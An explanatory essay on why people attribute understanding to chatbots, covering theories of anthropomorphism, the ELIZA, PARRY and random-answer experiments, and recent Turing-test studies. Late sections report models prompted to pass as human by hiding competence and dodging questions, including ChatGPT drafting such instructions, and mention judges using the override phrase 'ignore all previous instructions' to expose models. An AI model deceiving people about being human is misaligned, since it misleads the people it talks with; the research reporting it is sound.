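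The null result for loneliness is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. A reviewer was concerned about the low anthropomorphism scores, and *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* acknowledges that many answers were at the bottom of the scale and that the measures correlated poorly with one another. If nearly everyone answers "not at all" about an alarm clock, a real effect of loneliness would be very hard to detect.

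The desire to connect may predict how much people anthropomorphise a chatbot better than loneliness does. In Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games. Among the 78 who finished in the Replika group, loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with later anthropomorphism (ρ = .03). Guingrich and Graziano also measured the desire to connect by asking whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". This desire correlated with anthropomorphism in the Replika group (ρ = .40), but it did not predict how much the other group anthropomorphised the word games (ρ = .07).

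Other researchers have also found that wanting company is distinct from lacking it. In *Technology as a social companion*, Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2022) found that people more willing to socialise saw technology as more humanlike. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others anthropomorphised robots more, the reverse of the original prediction. This may be because chronic loneliness can make people distrustful and withdrawn, so they stop seeking company from anyone.

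The three-factor theory was always about a motive, so measuring that motive directly is fair. Researchers could still replace a measure each time it fails, but Guingrich and Graziano avoided this by registering both of their predictions beforehand. One succeeded and the other failed. However, they did not change anyone's desire to connect, and people who want company may differ in other ways. An experiment that changed this desire would be a good test, because none of the other theories directly explains why the same replies should seem more human to a user who wants company.

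### Attributing beliefs because it works

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs to a machine can be a sensible strategy. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to do whatever would achieve its goals if those beliefs were true.

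A chess program shows why the third approach, Dennett's intentional stance, is useful. Nobody can calculate the program's moves in their head from the voltages in its circuits, and few opponents know its code. But an opponent who supposes that it wants to win and that it has noticed the threat to its queen can predict that it will probably move the queen. This prediction takes little effort and is usually right. Dennett bases his case on this kind of success, not on an experiment. Heider and Simmel unintentionally supplied another example when they used a few "anthropomorphic" words to describe their own film, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow.

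Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Paris, gets an answer about the French city, and thinks, "It believes I mean the one in France." She specifies Paris, Texas, and gets the answer she wanted. Attributing a belief to the chatbot helped her explain the mistake and fix it, so it would be strange to accuse her of over-attribution. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably enough. Searle would have objected that people outside his Chinese room could predict its answers in the same way, even though he, inside it, understood no Chinese. The user's way of thinking was useful whichever of them is right.

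Attributing mental states to a chatbot becomes an error when the resulting predictions fail. A user may expect the chatbot to remember a promise next week because a friend would, or assume that it will tell her when it doesn't know something. She may also move from "it believes I meant France" to "it was embarrassed to be wrong", although assuming embarrassment doesn't help her predict its next answer. On Dennett's view, people should favour attributing beliefs and goals over feelings that make no difference to behaviour. They should also stop attributing mental states when they have a better way to predict what the machine will do. ELIZA's keyword rules provide one, but a language model's parameters do not.

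*On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes people who spontaneously treat computers as having minds while explicitly recognising that they don't. This fits easily with Dennett's theory, but also with the theory that people follow social habits without thinking. To distinguish between the two, an experimenter could set up a task in which describing the computer as having a mind doesn't help people predict what it will do. People who use such descriptions as a strategy should then stop using them, while people acting out of habit should continue.

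### From fluent language to thought

Philosophers have treated fluent language as a sign of thought since at least Descartes. Freire and colleagues recall his view that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people handle. He took that ability as the only reliable outward sign of thought.

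Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, argue that fluent language is no longer a reliable sign of thought, and that it is a fallacy to assume that anything good at language must be good at thought. They distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are", even though "bedroom" is singular, and that "a beautiful five days" is good English although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a grasp of what other people think.

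Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Certain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, respond whenever people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, understand computer code or think about someone else's state of mind. People with global aphasia have lost, through brain damage, nearly all ability to speak or understand language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about causes and handle complicated social situations. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites newer work with aphasia patients that also suggests logical reasoning doesn't depend on natural language.

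If the two are separate, why did the inference work for so long? Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, points out that for most of history open-ended language came almost entirely from people, and Bayes' rule shows why that mattered. Let T mean that a speaker can think and F that it converses fluently about anything. Then

P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)].

The last fraction compares how often thinkers are fluent with how often non-thinkers are. When nothing without thought could hold an open-ended conversation, P(F | not T) was close to zero, so the fraction was enormous and fluency was nearly conclusive evidence of thought. A machine that learns to produce fluent text without the other abilities raises P(F | not T), which makes fluency weaker evidence of thought, though not evidence against it. We then have to look at other evidence, such as whether the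 machine can solve a new problem.

In their 2024 revision, Mahowald and colleagues judged language models nearly human in formal competence but patchy in functional competence. That judgment is now partly out of date. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (June 2026) reports that models often surpass people on a variety of cognitively interesting tasks. A user who assumes that a fluent chatbot can reason is therefore right more often than in 2023. But she still can't use fluency to spot the exceptions, because a chatbot can be just as fluent when its reasoning has gone wrong.

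The brain evidence shows only that language and thought are separable in people, and a language model could be organised quite differently. Mahowald and colleagues accept that models pick up many non-linguistic abilities from text, because people put so much of what they know into words.

If fluency persuades people, they should credit a chatbot with less understanding when it gives the same correct answer in broken English. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked their participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Their reasons were mostly about how it conversed. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their perspective and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, though 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire. A conversation can flow because the sentences are good or because both sides keep it going, and these answers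 don't distinguish the two.

### Conversation as joint work

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, thought the program depended on its users doing what people always do in conversation. He disagreed with the view that they were simply deluded about what it could do.

Garfinkel argued that conversation rests on what he called *trust conditions*. Each person assumes that the other is following the same rules, and that the other assumes the same in return. Each also treats the other as competent until the other shows otherwise. People can protect these assumptions by letting a doubtful remark pass or adjusting the rules as they go. When a reply makes no sense, they look for an interpretation that would make sense of it, or ask a question that lets the speaker repair it.

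His colleague Harvey Sacks added that each turn in a conversation shows how the speaker understood the previous one, and can change what that earlier turn meant. If a woman mentions her father and ELIZA asks about her family, the question makes her remark look like the start of a discussion of her family. ELIZA only has to produce something that could pass for a next turn, because she answers as if they were having that discussion, and her answer makes the question look well chosen.

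Garfinkel thought this extra effort could even make the conversation more satisfying, since people become invested in what they have worked to make sense of. He drew partly on his own experiments, in which people made sense of random yes-or-no answers. But as Weizenbaum also saw, people stop treating the partner as competent after several failed attempts to repair the conversation.

The theory predicts that people who take part in a conversation will find more understanding in the replies than people who only read the transcript, because only the participants had to make the replies fit. If fluency alone were responsible, both groups should judge alike. The theory also predicts that the impression will rise and fall with the success of repairs during the conversation, whatever the user believes about how the program works.

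Modern chatbots are hard to reconcile with the part of Garfinkel's explanation that concerns effort. They need much less repair than ELIZA did, so if satisfaction came mainly from the extra work, users should find them less rewarding. A defender could reply that a good chatbot never gives users a reason to stop presuming it is competent. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, similarly say that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but goes unchallenged with a language model. In that case, the presumption of competence matters more than the effort, and it becomes hard to separate Garfinkel's explanation from the chatbot's real ability to keep up a conversation.

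### Comparing the predictions

| Explanation | Knowing how the machine works | Longer exposure | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick perception of agency** | May change the considered judgement, but not the first impression | The impression returns whenever the cues do | No direct effect |
| **Three-factor theory** | Weakens attribution by offering another way to explain the behaviour | Weakens it as people learn about the machine, unless the machine stays hard to predict | Strengthens it, if lonely people want company |
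| **Intentional stance** | Weakens it only if the knowledge gives better predictions | Depends on how well the predictions turn out | No direct effect |
| **Fluent language to thought** | Weakens it once people learn that fluency and thought can come apart | Little change until errors in reasoning become obvious | No direct effect |
| **Conversation as joint work** | Little effect while the user keeps cooperating | Lasts until repeated repairs fail | No direct effect |

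The evidence on exposure to AI doesn't yet favour any of the theories. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in anthropomorphism between heavy and light users of AI, whereas Göbel and colleagues found that frequent users saw chatbots as more humanlike. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of exposure, because people choose how much to use a chatbot, and those who find it humanlike may use it more often.

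## Experiments with random and rule-bound replies

Garfinkel's view of conversation grew partly out of experiments in which the replies had nothing to do with what people said. In any study of a modern chatbot, people can dispute whether the chatbot understands. These experiments avoid that dispute because a random sequence determines the replies, so anyone who finds understanding behind them is mistaken. Programs with simple rules are nearly as clear-cut, because researchers can read the rules and see how little of a sentence they use.

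### The counsellor who answered at random

Garfinkel ran the first of his yes-no experiments in 1946, while teaching in Atlanta for a few months. In the best-known version, from the late 1950s, he told students that he was exploring alternative means of psychotherapy. Each student spoke to a counsellor through a microphone about a serious personal problem and could ask only yes-or-no questions. The answers came in a random order, but the students didn't know this. After each answer, the microphone went dead and the student reflected on the reply.

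The students took the answers as advice, and even found answers to questions they hadn't asked. They often said they knew "in a glance" what the counsellor meant, as opposed to what he had literally said. When an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he had in mind, or waited for later answers to make sense of it.

A student might ask a counsellor whether he should keep seeing his girlfriend and hear "no", then ask whether he should break up with her and hear "no" again. Random answers to two opposite questions will contradict each other half the time. The student can reconcile them by deciding that the counsellor wants him to see her less often, or thinks she should be the one to end it. Either way, he has assumed the counsellor has an opinion about the relationship.

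The yes-no format made this easy. The students put the whole content of the advice into their questions, so either answer was always grammatical and on topic. They also had good reason to trust the counsellor, whom they took for a human professional, and Garfinkel's request that they reflect on each answer encouraged them to interpret it. He reported that participants were often more satisfied with random answers, but showing that the randomness was responsible would require a comparison with students who got considered answers to the same questions.

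Garfinkel would not have called the students mistaken. At a meeting in Los Angeles in 1964, the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should correct people who believe in them. Garfinkel answered that a sociologist's job is to explain how people make witches real for one another. He likewise thought that the meaning people found in random answers was a real product of their work. But a student could go home with a useful plan and still be wrong to believe that the counsellor said "no" because of what he had heard about the girlfriend. That kind of false belief is the one that matters for over-attribution.

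### ELIZA as a laboratory instrument

Weizenbaum wanted to study such beliefs in experiments. In 1962 he had sarcastically proposed measuring an AI program's success by the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they took to realize it. In his 1966 paper on ELIZA he suggested telling some subjects that a person in another room was typing the replies, then making the program steadily worse to find when they stopped believing this. Shrager describes an outline for a further paper, in which Weizenbaum wrote that people can feel understood when the other party has understood only a fragment of what they said. He never finished that paper or ran the experiments.

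Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, who worked at a psychiatric laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, ran ELIZA on experimental subjects with a slightly different script called YapYap. Two human speakers adjust to each other, which makes it hard to tell who caused what. ELIZA held one side of the conversation constant by applying the same rules to every subject. In one exchange that they published in 1967, a subject reports being very depressed and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. The subject says the feelings usually start on the way to work, and the program asks for a little more detail, which it could have done after almost any remark.

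McGuire and his colleagues complained that such plausible conversations often led to disputes about the computer's alleged intelligence, which distracted people from its use as a simplified model of communication. Printouts from their experiment survive in Garfinkel's papers. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, a website run by Shrager, they are the only known conversations between real people and the original program, apart from the famous dialogue that Weizenbaum edited and published. They are therefore better evidence of how people typed to ELIZA than that dialogue is.

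Garfinkel joined the group's discussions at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. In a 1966 grant proposal, he had pointed out that an analyst can know all the machine's rules while the user knows none. Anything in the conversation that the rules can't explain must come from the user. He also proposed varying what users believed about their partner, including whether it was a person or a machine.

In 1969 Garfinkel began similar work at the University of California, Los Angeles, with LYRIC, a program built to teach physics and mathematics. His student William Korn wrote a script for it that answered "Your what?" whenever somebody typed "my", and two more that randomised the replies to make them unpredictable. Fifteen trial runs survive. In some of them Garfinkel and Korn tried to cause trouble, for instance by typing in a Beatles song, until LYRIC displayed a message that it had to return control to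 its supervisor. The funding never came and the work stopped. Since the known users were the experimenters, the runs provide almost no evidence of how an unsuspecting person would have interpreted the random scripts.

In a note on one printout, Garfinkel distinguished having a conversation for the first time, when the next line is still unknown, from inspecting the finished text afterwards. Most of the judges in the next set of experiments only inspected finished text.

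### PARRY and the psychiatrists

PARRY simulated a paranoid patient. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built the program with colleagues to model paranoid thinking. It matched what the interviewer typed against stored patterns, skipping words it didn't recognise, and tended to steer the conversation towards a story about gambling, bookmakers and gangsters.

Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, had psychiatrists rate how paranoid PARRY and real patients seemed. Colby's draft book chapter *Validation* (1973) describes the method fully. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a paranoid hospital patient by teletype. The researchers told them only that they would be interviewing hospital patients, though some suspected the computer was doing more than passing messages. After every reply, the psychiatrists rated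 its paranoia from 0 to 9 and explained the rating aloud. An assistant corrected the spelling in their questions before PARRY received them, but she never altered its answers.

Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts of the interviews. Across both groups, PARRY was rated the more paranoid in 15 of the 35 comparisons that were not ties. The interviewers' spoken comments are more revealing than these scores. One psychiatrist noticed PARRY's failures and found a human reason for each. When he asked "How do you mean?", PARRY replied "Shouldn't I be?", and he remarked that his question "didn't work too well". When it answered another of his questions with a question, he called this a kind of evasiveness common in paranoia. Later he recognised a reply about gangsters as a non sequitur, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

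These psychiatrists had not been asked to look for a machine, so Colby and his colleague Franklin Hilf asked others to do so. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reported that experts could not tell the program from the patients, and *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) gave the counts. Colby and Hilf mailed a pair of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was the machine. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They did the same with 100 computer scientists, whose knowledge of computers apparently did not help, since 32 of the 67 who replied were right. In total, 53 of 108 judges chose correctly, about what guessing would produce.

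A judge who took PARRY for the patient also took a real patient for the program, so each wrong answer contained two mistakes. The test therefore shows that the judges couldn't tell the two apart, but not that they were biased towards seeing people in machines.

Colby and Hilf then made a much worse version of the program, which chose among PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer had said. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and 69 others read a transcript alongside one from a patient. Thirty-four of the readers identified the machine and 35 did not. In *Validation*, Colby concluded that a test is weak if a poor model can pass it.

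Judges might do better if they could ask their own questions. Rapp (1990), in *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test*, summarises a later test that Colby described in 1981. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY on a terminal, in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes held a few days apart. After every exchange they recorded whether they thought they were talking with a person or the program, and how sure they were. Five of the ten identified PARRY correctly, which is again chance level, but with so few judges the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. It therefore doesn't show whether taking part in a conversation makes people better or worse judges than reading one.

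### Asking about comprehension directly

Colby and Hilf also asked psychiatrists to rate the replies on particular qualities, including "linguistic noncomprehension", or failure to understand what the interviewer had said. These ratings clearly separated the programs from the patients, but writers who retell the PARRY story usually mention only the failure to spot the machine. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers are worse. The patients have two columns because a separate group of psychiatrists rated each program against a patient.

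| | Patients | PARRY | Patients | Random version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noncomprehension** | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| **Thought disorder** | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| **Bizarreness** | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

One might suspect that ratings are simply a more sensitive instrument than a single guess, but sensitivity can't account for a gap this large. Colby and Hilf reported a *t* value for each comparison, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. Dividing *t* by the square root of the number of judges, *n*, gives the difference in standard deviations. If the differences between judges roughly follow a normal curve, the share of judges who rated the program worse than the patient is about

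Φ(t/√n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For thought disorder in the random version, t = 8.18 and n = 26, so t/√n is about 1.6 and the share is about 95%. For noncomprehension, t = 4.51 and n = 25, and the share is about 82%. Yet only 49% picked the random version as the machine, although the same mailing asked for both the guess and the ratings.

So most of the psychiatrists noticed that something was wrong with the random replies, and they rated those replies lower for comprehension. But when asked which author was a machine, they apparently didn't treat the incoherence as a clue, and some may have thought the more disordered transcript sounded more like a real patient. A judge can therefore mistake a program for a person without finding its answers intelligent.

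The direct question had limits too. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY performed significantly better than the random version on these qualities, but by their own figures the difference in noncomprehension was not significant (t = 1.39). Judges did not reliably rate a program that used the interviewer's words above one that ignored them, though the groups were small enough that a real difference of a point could have gone undetected. The random version comprehended nothing, yet its average score for noncomprehension was 2.8, less than half its score for thought disorder. The psychiatrists seem to have attributed most of the nonsense to mental illness, when the real cause was that the program had not processed the questions. They may also have been misled by replies that fit by chance, because a sentence such as "People make me nervous" suits many of the questions a psychiatrist asks.

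### Does paranoia excuse the nonsense?

An obvious objection is that Colby gave his program an easy role. People expect a paranoid patient to be evasive, hostile and hard to follow, so explaining away a strange reply is part of a psychiatrist's job. In Rapp's example, somebody asks PARRY how it would pay for rent and food outside hospital, and it replies that it's about eight o'clock, an answer few people would accept from a bank clerk.

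The patients' scores weaken part of this objection. Paranoid patients averaged only 0.7 and 0.5 for noncomprehension, so they nearly always followed the question, however suspicious their answers were. Paranoia therefore doesn't explain well why a reply would ignore what the interviewer said, and psychiatrists were well placed to know this. One of the eight interviewers came close to seeing the difference. While interviewing a real patient after PARRY, he remarked that this man's answer, unlike PARRY's, at least had "a certain amount of appropriateness", but he concluded that the man was more willing to talk.

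But the objection does limit how far the results generalise. Colby included interviews with patients who weren't paranoid, and psychiatrists rated almost all of their replies 0 for paranoia, which ruled out the possibility that anyone would seem paranoid over a teletype. These interviews did not test whether random replies could pass for those of someone judges expect to make sense, such as a patient recovering from an operation. Garfinkel's counsellor was supposed to make sense but could only say "yes" or "no", and ELIZA's therapist had a professional reason to say very little. In each experiment, the role or the format meant that the replies weren't held to the ordinary standard of relevance, so we can't infer from them how long random replies would pass in a conversation where that standard applied.

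## Tests in which judges try to tell machines from people

Colby's psychiatrists expected a paranoid patient, so they could excuse many of PARRY's strange answers. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a harder test in 1950, the imitation game, now called the Turing test or imitation test. Dawkins took it as a test of consciousness. The machine has to pass for an ordinary person, and a judge can ask about anything from chess to poetry, so strange answers can't be excused in the same way.

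### Turing's game and the meaning of chance

Turing began with a parlour game in which a judge sends typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, followed his design and ran the man-woman version too. In that version, 16 of 37 judges (43%) identified the man, about what guessing would produce, so the usual modern standard of 50% seems a fair substitute for Turing's.

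Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast of how good machines would be, not part of his criterion for passing. Some people have since confused the two and treated any machine that fools 30% of judges as having passed.

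In 1952 Turing described a simpler format in which a jury questions a single partner, who may be a person or a machine. Many modern tests use one judge and one partner because this is easier to arrange, but the results are harder to interpret. Judges who can't tell the difference will call people and machines human equally often, but how often depends on how trusting the judges are. Trusting judges might call 80% of both human, and suspicious judges only 30%. If judges call a machine human 50% of the time, this is not evidence that they can't tell it from a person unless they also call real people human about 50% of the time.

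In the side-by-side format, as with PARRY's transcripts, the judge knows that exactly one partner is human, so a general tendency to mistake machines for people doesn't help the machine. Judges who can't tell them apart will pick the machine as the human half the time.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored an annual contest that began in 1991, with the psychologist Robert Epstein as its first director. According to Temtsin and colleagues, drawing on Epstein's account, the early rules limited each conversation to one topic, which the hidden partner chose, and judges ranked the partners by how human they seemed. The first winner, the program PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its irrelevant replies could pass for whimsy, and five of the ten judges took it for a person.

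The computer scientist Stuart Shieber considered this choice of topic a clever way round the rules, and thought that restricting the questions removed what made Turing's test demanding. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) quotes his remark that "a test based on fooling people is confoundingly simple to pass".

Judges in these contests mistook some of the hidden people for machines. This error is known as the confederate effect, after the contest's term for its hidden people. In 1991 three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, and one of them thought no human would know so much about the subject. In 2003 each of the two hidden people got the lowest possible score, "definitely a machine", from two judges. Shah and colleagues trace some cases to assumptions about general knowledge, because a judge may suspect a person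 who doesn't know something the judge thinks everybody knows.

The contest adopted the side-by-side format in 2004 and ended in 2019 without awarding its grand prize. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman received much more publicity in 2014, when it convinced 33% of judges that it was human at a competition organised by the University of Reading. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, relying on the 30% from Turing's forecast. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which may have made judges more tolerant when it misunderstood a question or didn't know an answer.

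### One partner at a time

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test and analysed 4,730 games of up to five minutes. They tried many prompts, the written instructions for how a language model should behave. Judges called GPT-4 human in 50% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst. The best prompt described a young, sassy person who typed carelessly, knew little and was bad at maths.

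Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA as a baseline. If judges were careless or guessing, ELIZA would score about as well as everything else, and a modern model's score of 50% would mean very little. Judges called ELIZA human in 22% of games and real people in 66%, so most were paying attention. But ELIZA also beat the model behind the original ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, which reached only 20% with its best prompt.

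In a better-controlled study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), 500 people each played one five-minute game as a judge or a hidden person. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Jones and Bergen said GPT-4 had passed because its score did not differ significantly from 50%, while ELIZA's did.

Comparing *m* with *h* weakens that claim. Judges called people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so as a group they had a slight ability to tell them apart. If half the partners had been people and half GPT-4, judges would have been right about 57% of the time, the average of 67% and 46%. This advantage disappeared in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the test with students as judges and a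 newer model, GPT-4o. The students called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and people human 71% of the time.

Judges in the 2024 test mistook a third of the real people for AI. They most often said that these partners seemed to be forcing a persona, were too informal or lacked personality. Jones and Bergen suggest that this error becomes more common as machines improve, because a judge who thinks a machine could have written almost anything has less reason to believe that any partner is human. Results were similar in an online game where more than 1.5 million players held two-minute chats. They mistook about 27% of people for bots and 40% of bots for people.

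### Side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) moved to Turing's original format. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and the hidden person. The judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and just over four minutes.

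Some models received only a short prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human and gave background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A third experiment extended the games to 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

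| | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5, persona** | 69% | 76% | – |
| **GPT-5, persona** | – | – | 59% |
| **Llama 3.1, persona** | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| **GPT-4.5, no persona** | 28% | 42% | – |
| **Llama 3.1, no persona** | 26% | 47% | – |
| **GPT-4o, no persona** | 17% | 25% | – |
| **ELIZA** | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, though it is far more capable. Students were harder to fool than online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but most still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a real fellow student.

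### Why 73% is not chance

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. They chose the real person in the other 69, or 27%. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen the machine about 127 times, with a standard deviation of

√(254 × ½ × ½) ≈ 8.

The actual count of 185 is (185 − 127)/8, or about 7.3 standard deviations, above the 127 expected from guessing, so the judges were not guessing. They were responding to real differences between the machine and the people, but drawing the wrong conclusion about which was which. Reversing every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, nearly as often as the judges were right about ELIZA (77%). A perfect imitation would have been judged human about 50% of the time.

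This doesn't mean that most judges misread the signs. Suppose that a share *q* of them always did and the rest guessed. Then

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = 0.73,

which gives *q* = 0.46. If some judges read the signs correctly, the share who misread them must have been larger.

Jones and Bergen accept that a score as far from 50% as GPT-4.5's 73% might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that if two people competed, one might well seem more human to most judges because of that person's writing style, and that a successful machine only has to beat the majority of people. They add that the real people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. That seems plausible, and would mean the score partly measures how much one character appeals to judges.

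In a test in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 side by side, in Finnish. Everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language, and many judges assumed that only a person would use the spoken form. In 23 rounds, judges gave colloquial language as their reason for thinking a partner was human. They were right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier studies where people pretended to belong to a group, such as a religious or ethnic community, language had been the most reliable way to catch the impostor. It was unreliable here because ChatGPT could write colloquial Finnish convincingly.

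### Longer tests and better judges

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit in their side-by-side test, and 36 of 37 judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Games against it lasted 14 minutes on average. Temtsin and colleagues attributed other researchers' reports of a pass to the five-minute limit, but in their own data the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. They also instructed the model to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang, so the instructions may explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

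The 15-minute experiment supports this explanation. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter games and still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 and ELIZA each scored about ten points lower than they did with online workers at five minutes, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but neither drop is large enough to rule out chance.

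The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few judges, the true success rate among those who decided could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. Segersven and Henttonen told ChatGPT how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, which removed one possible clue.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take. This limitation seems to have weakened, at least in the newer model that Segersven and Henttonen used. They explained their experiment to ChatGPT, asked for suitable instructions, and used what it wrote as their prompt. The instructions were to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful, forget details, and sometimes dodge a question.

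A machine that passes as human in typed conversation may not do so in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues used 72,191 tests across six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and estimating colours, and found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

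Nobody has yet shown how well experts would do. In the 2024 and 2026 studies, judges who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, and neither were those who used chatbots more often. But the judges rated their own knowledge, so these results may not apply to researchers who study these systems. Practice may help more. In the 2023 study, judges became more accurate as they played more games, although those who kept playing may also have been more interested in the task.

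Judges may also do better when they know the subject of the conversation well. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, which a general judge might not have noticed. But GPT-4.5 fooled most of the students in San Diego, even though they shared a campus and a course with the real person.

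### What judges looked for

Turing imagined judges asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. In Jones and Bergen's 2026 study, only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61%, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing writing style, such as typing errors, or how the conversation flowed, though some just said they could tell.

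The most accurate judges typed nonsense or used a well-known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Judges who asked about the weather or human experiences were the least accurate, although in 2024 those who asked about human experiences had been right 75% of the time. Jones and Bergen think such questions are now easy for models because their training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. These figures don't prove that any strategy works, since skilful judges may prefer certain questions.

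When judges called a partner human, one of their most accurate reasons was that the partner didn't know something. This makes sense because a chatbot in 2026 can answer far more questions than any individual. It also means a judge may choose the partner who seems to understand less. GPT-4's prompts in the earlier tests had told it to be bad at maths and not very knowledgeable, so it had to hide some of its competence to do well.

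Even the verdicts in ELIZA's favour are poor evidence of the ELIZA effect, because judges could mistake it for a person without thinking that it understood them. They chose it over a real person in 23% of the five-minute games. Some were probably inattentive, but many explained that their partner had been sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They had noticed that ELIZA didn't behave like a modern chatbot and concluded that it must be a person.

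### What a pass can show

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine. Both ideas can change quickly. If Finnish judges learn that ChatGPT writes good colloquial Finnish, the same replies may fool fewer of them next year, even though the model's understanding hasn't changed. A pass rate therefore can't measure how much understanding a machine has, or how much people credit it with.

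Sceptics say that the models pass by using tricks such as slang and spelling mistakes. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks can't be enough in the side-by-side format, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. But if judges decide mainly on style, a machine with the right style could win as long as the rest of its conversation was unremarkable. The evidence on how much the underlying model matters is mixed. In 2023, GPT-4 passed 50% of its games with the best prompt, while GPT-3.5 passed only 14% of its 28 games with the same prompt. In 2024, an adapted version of that prompt worked about equally well for both.

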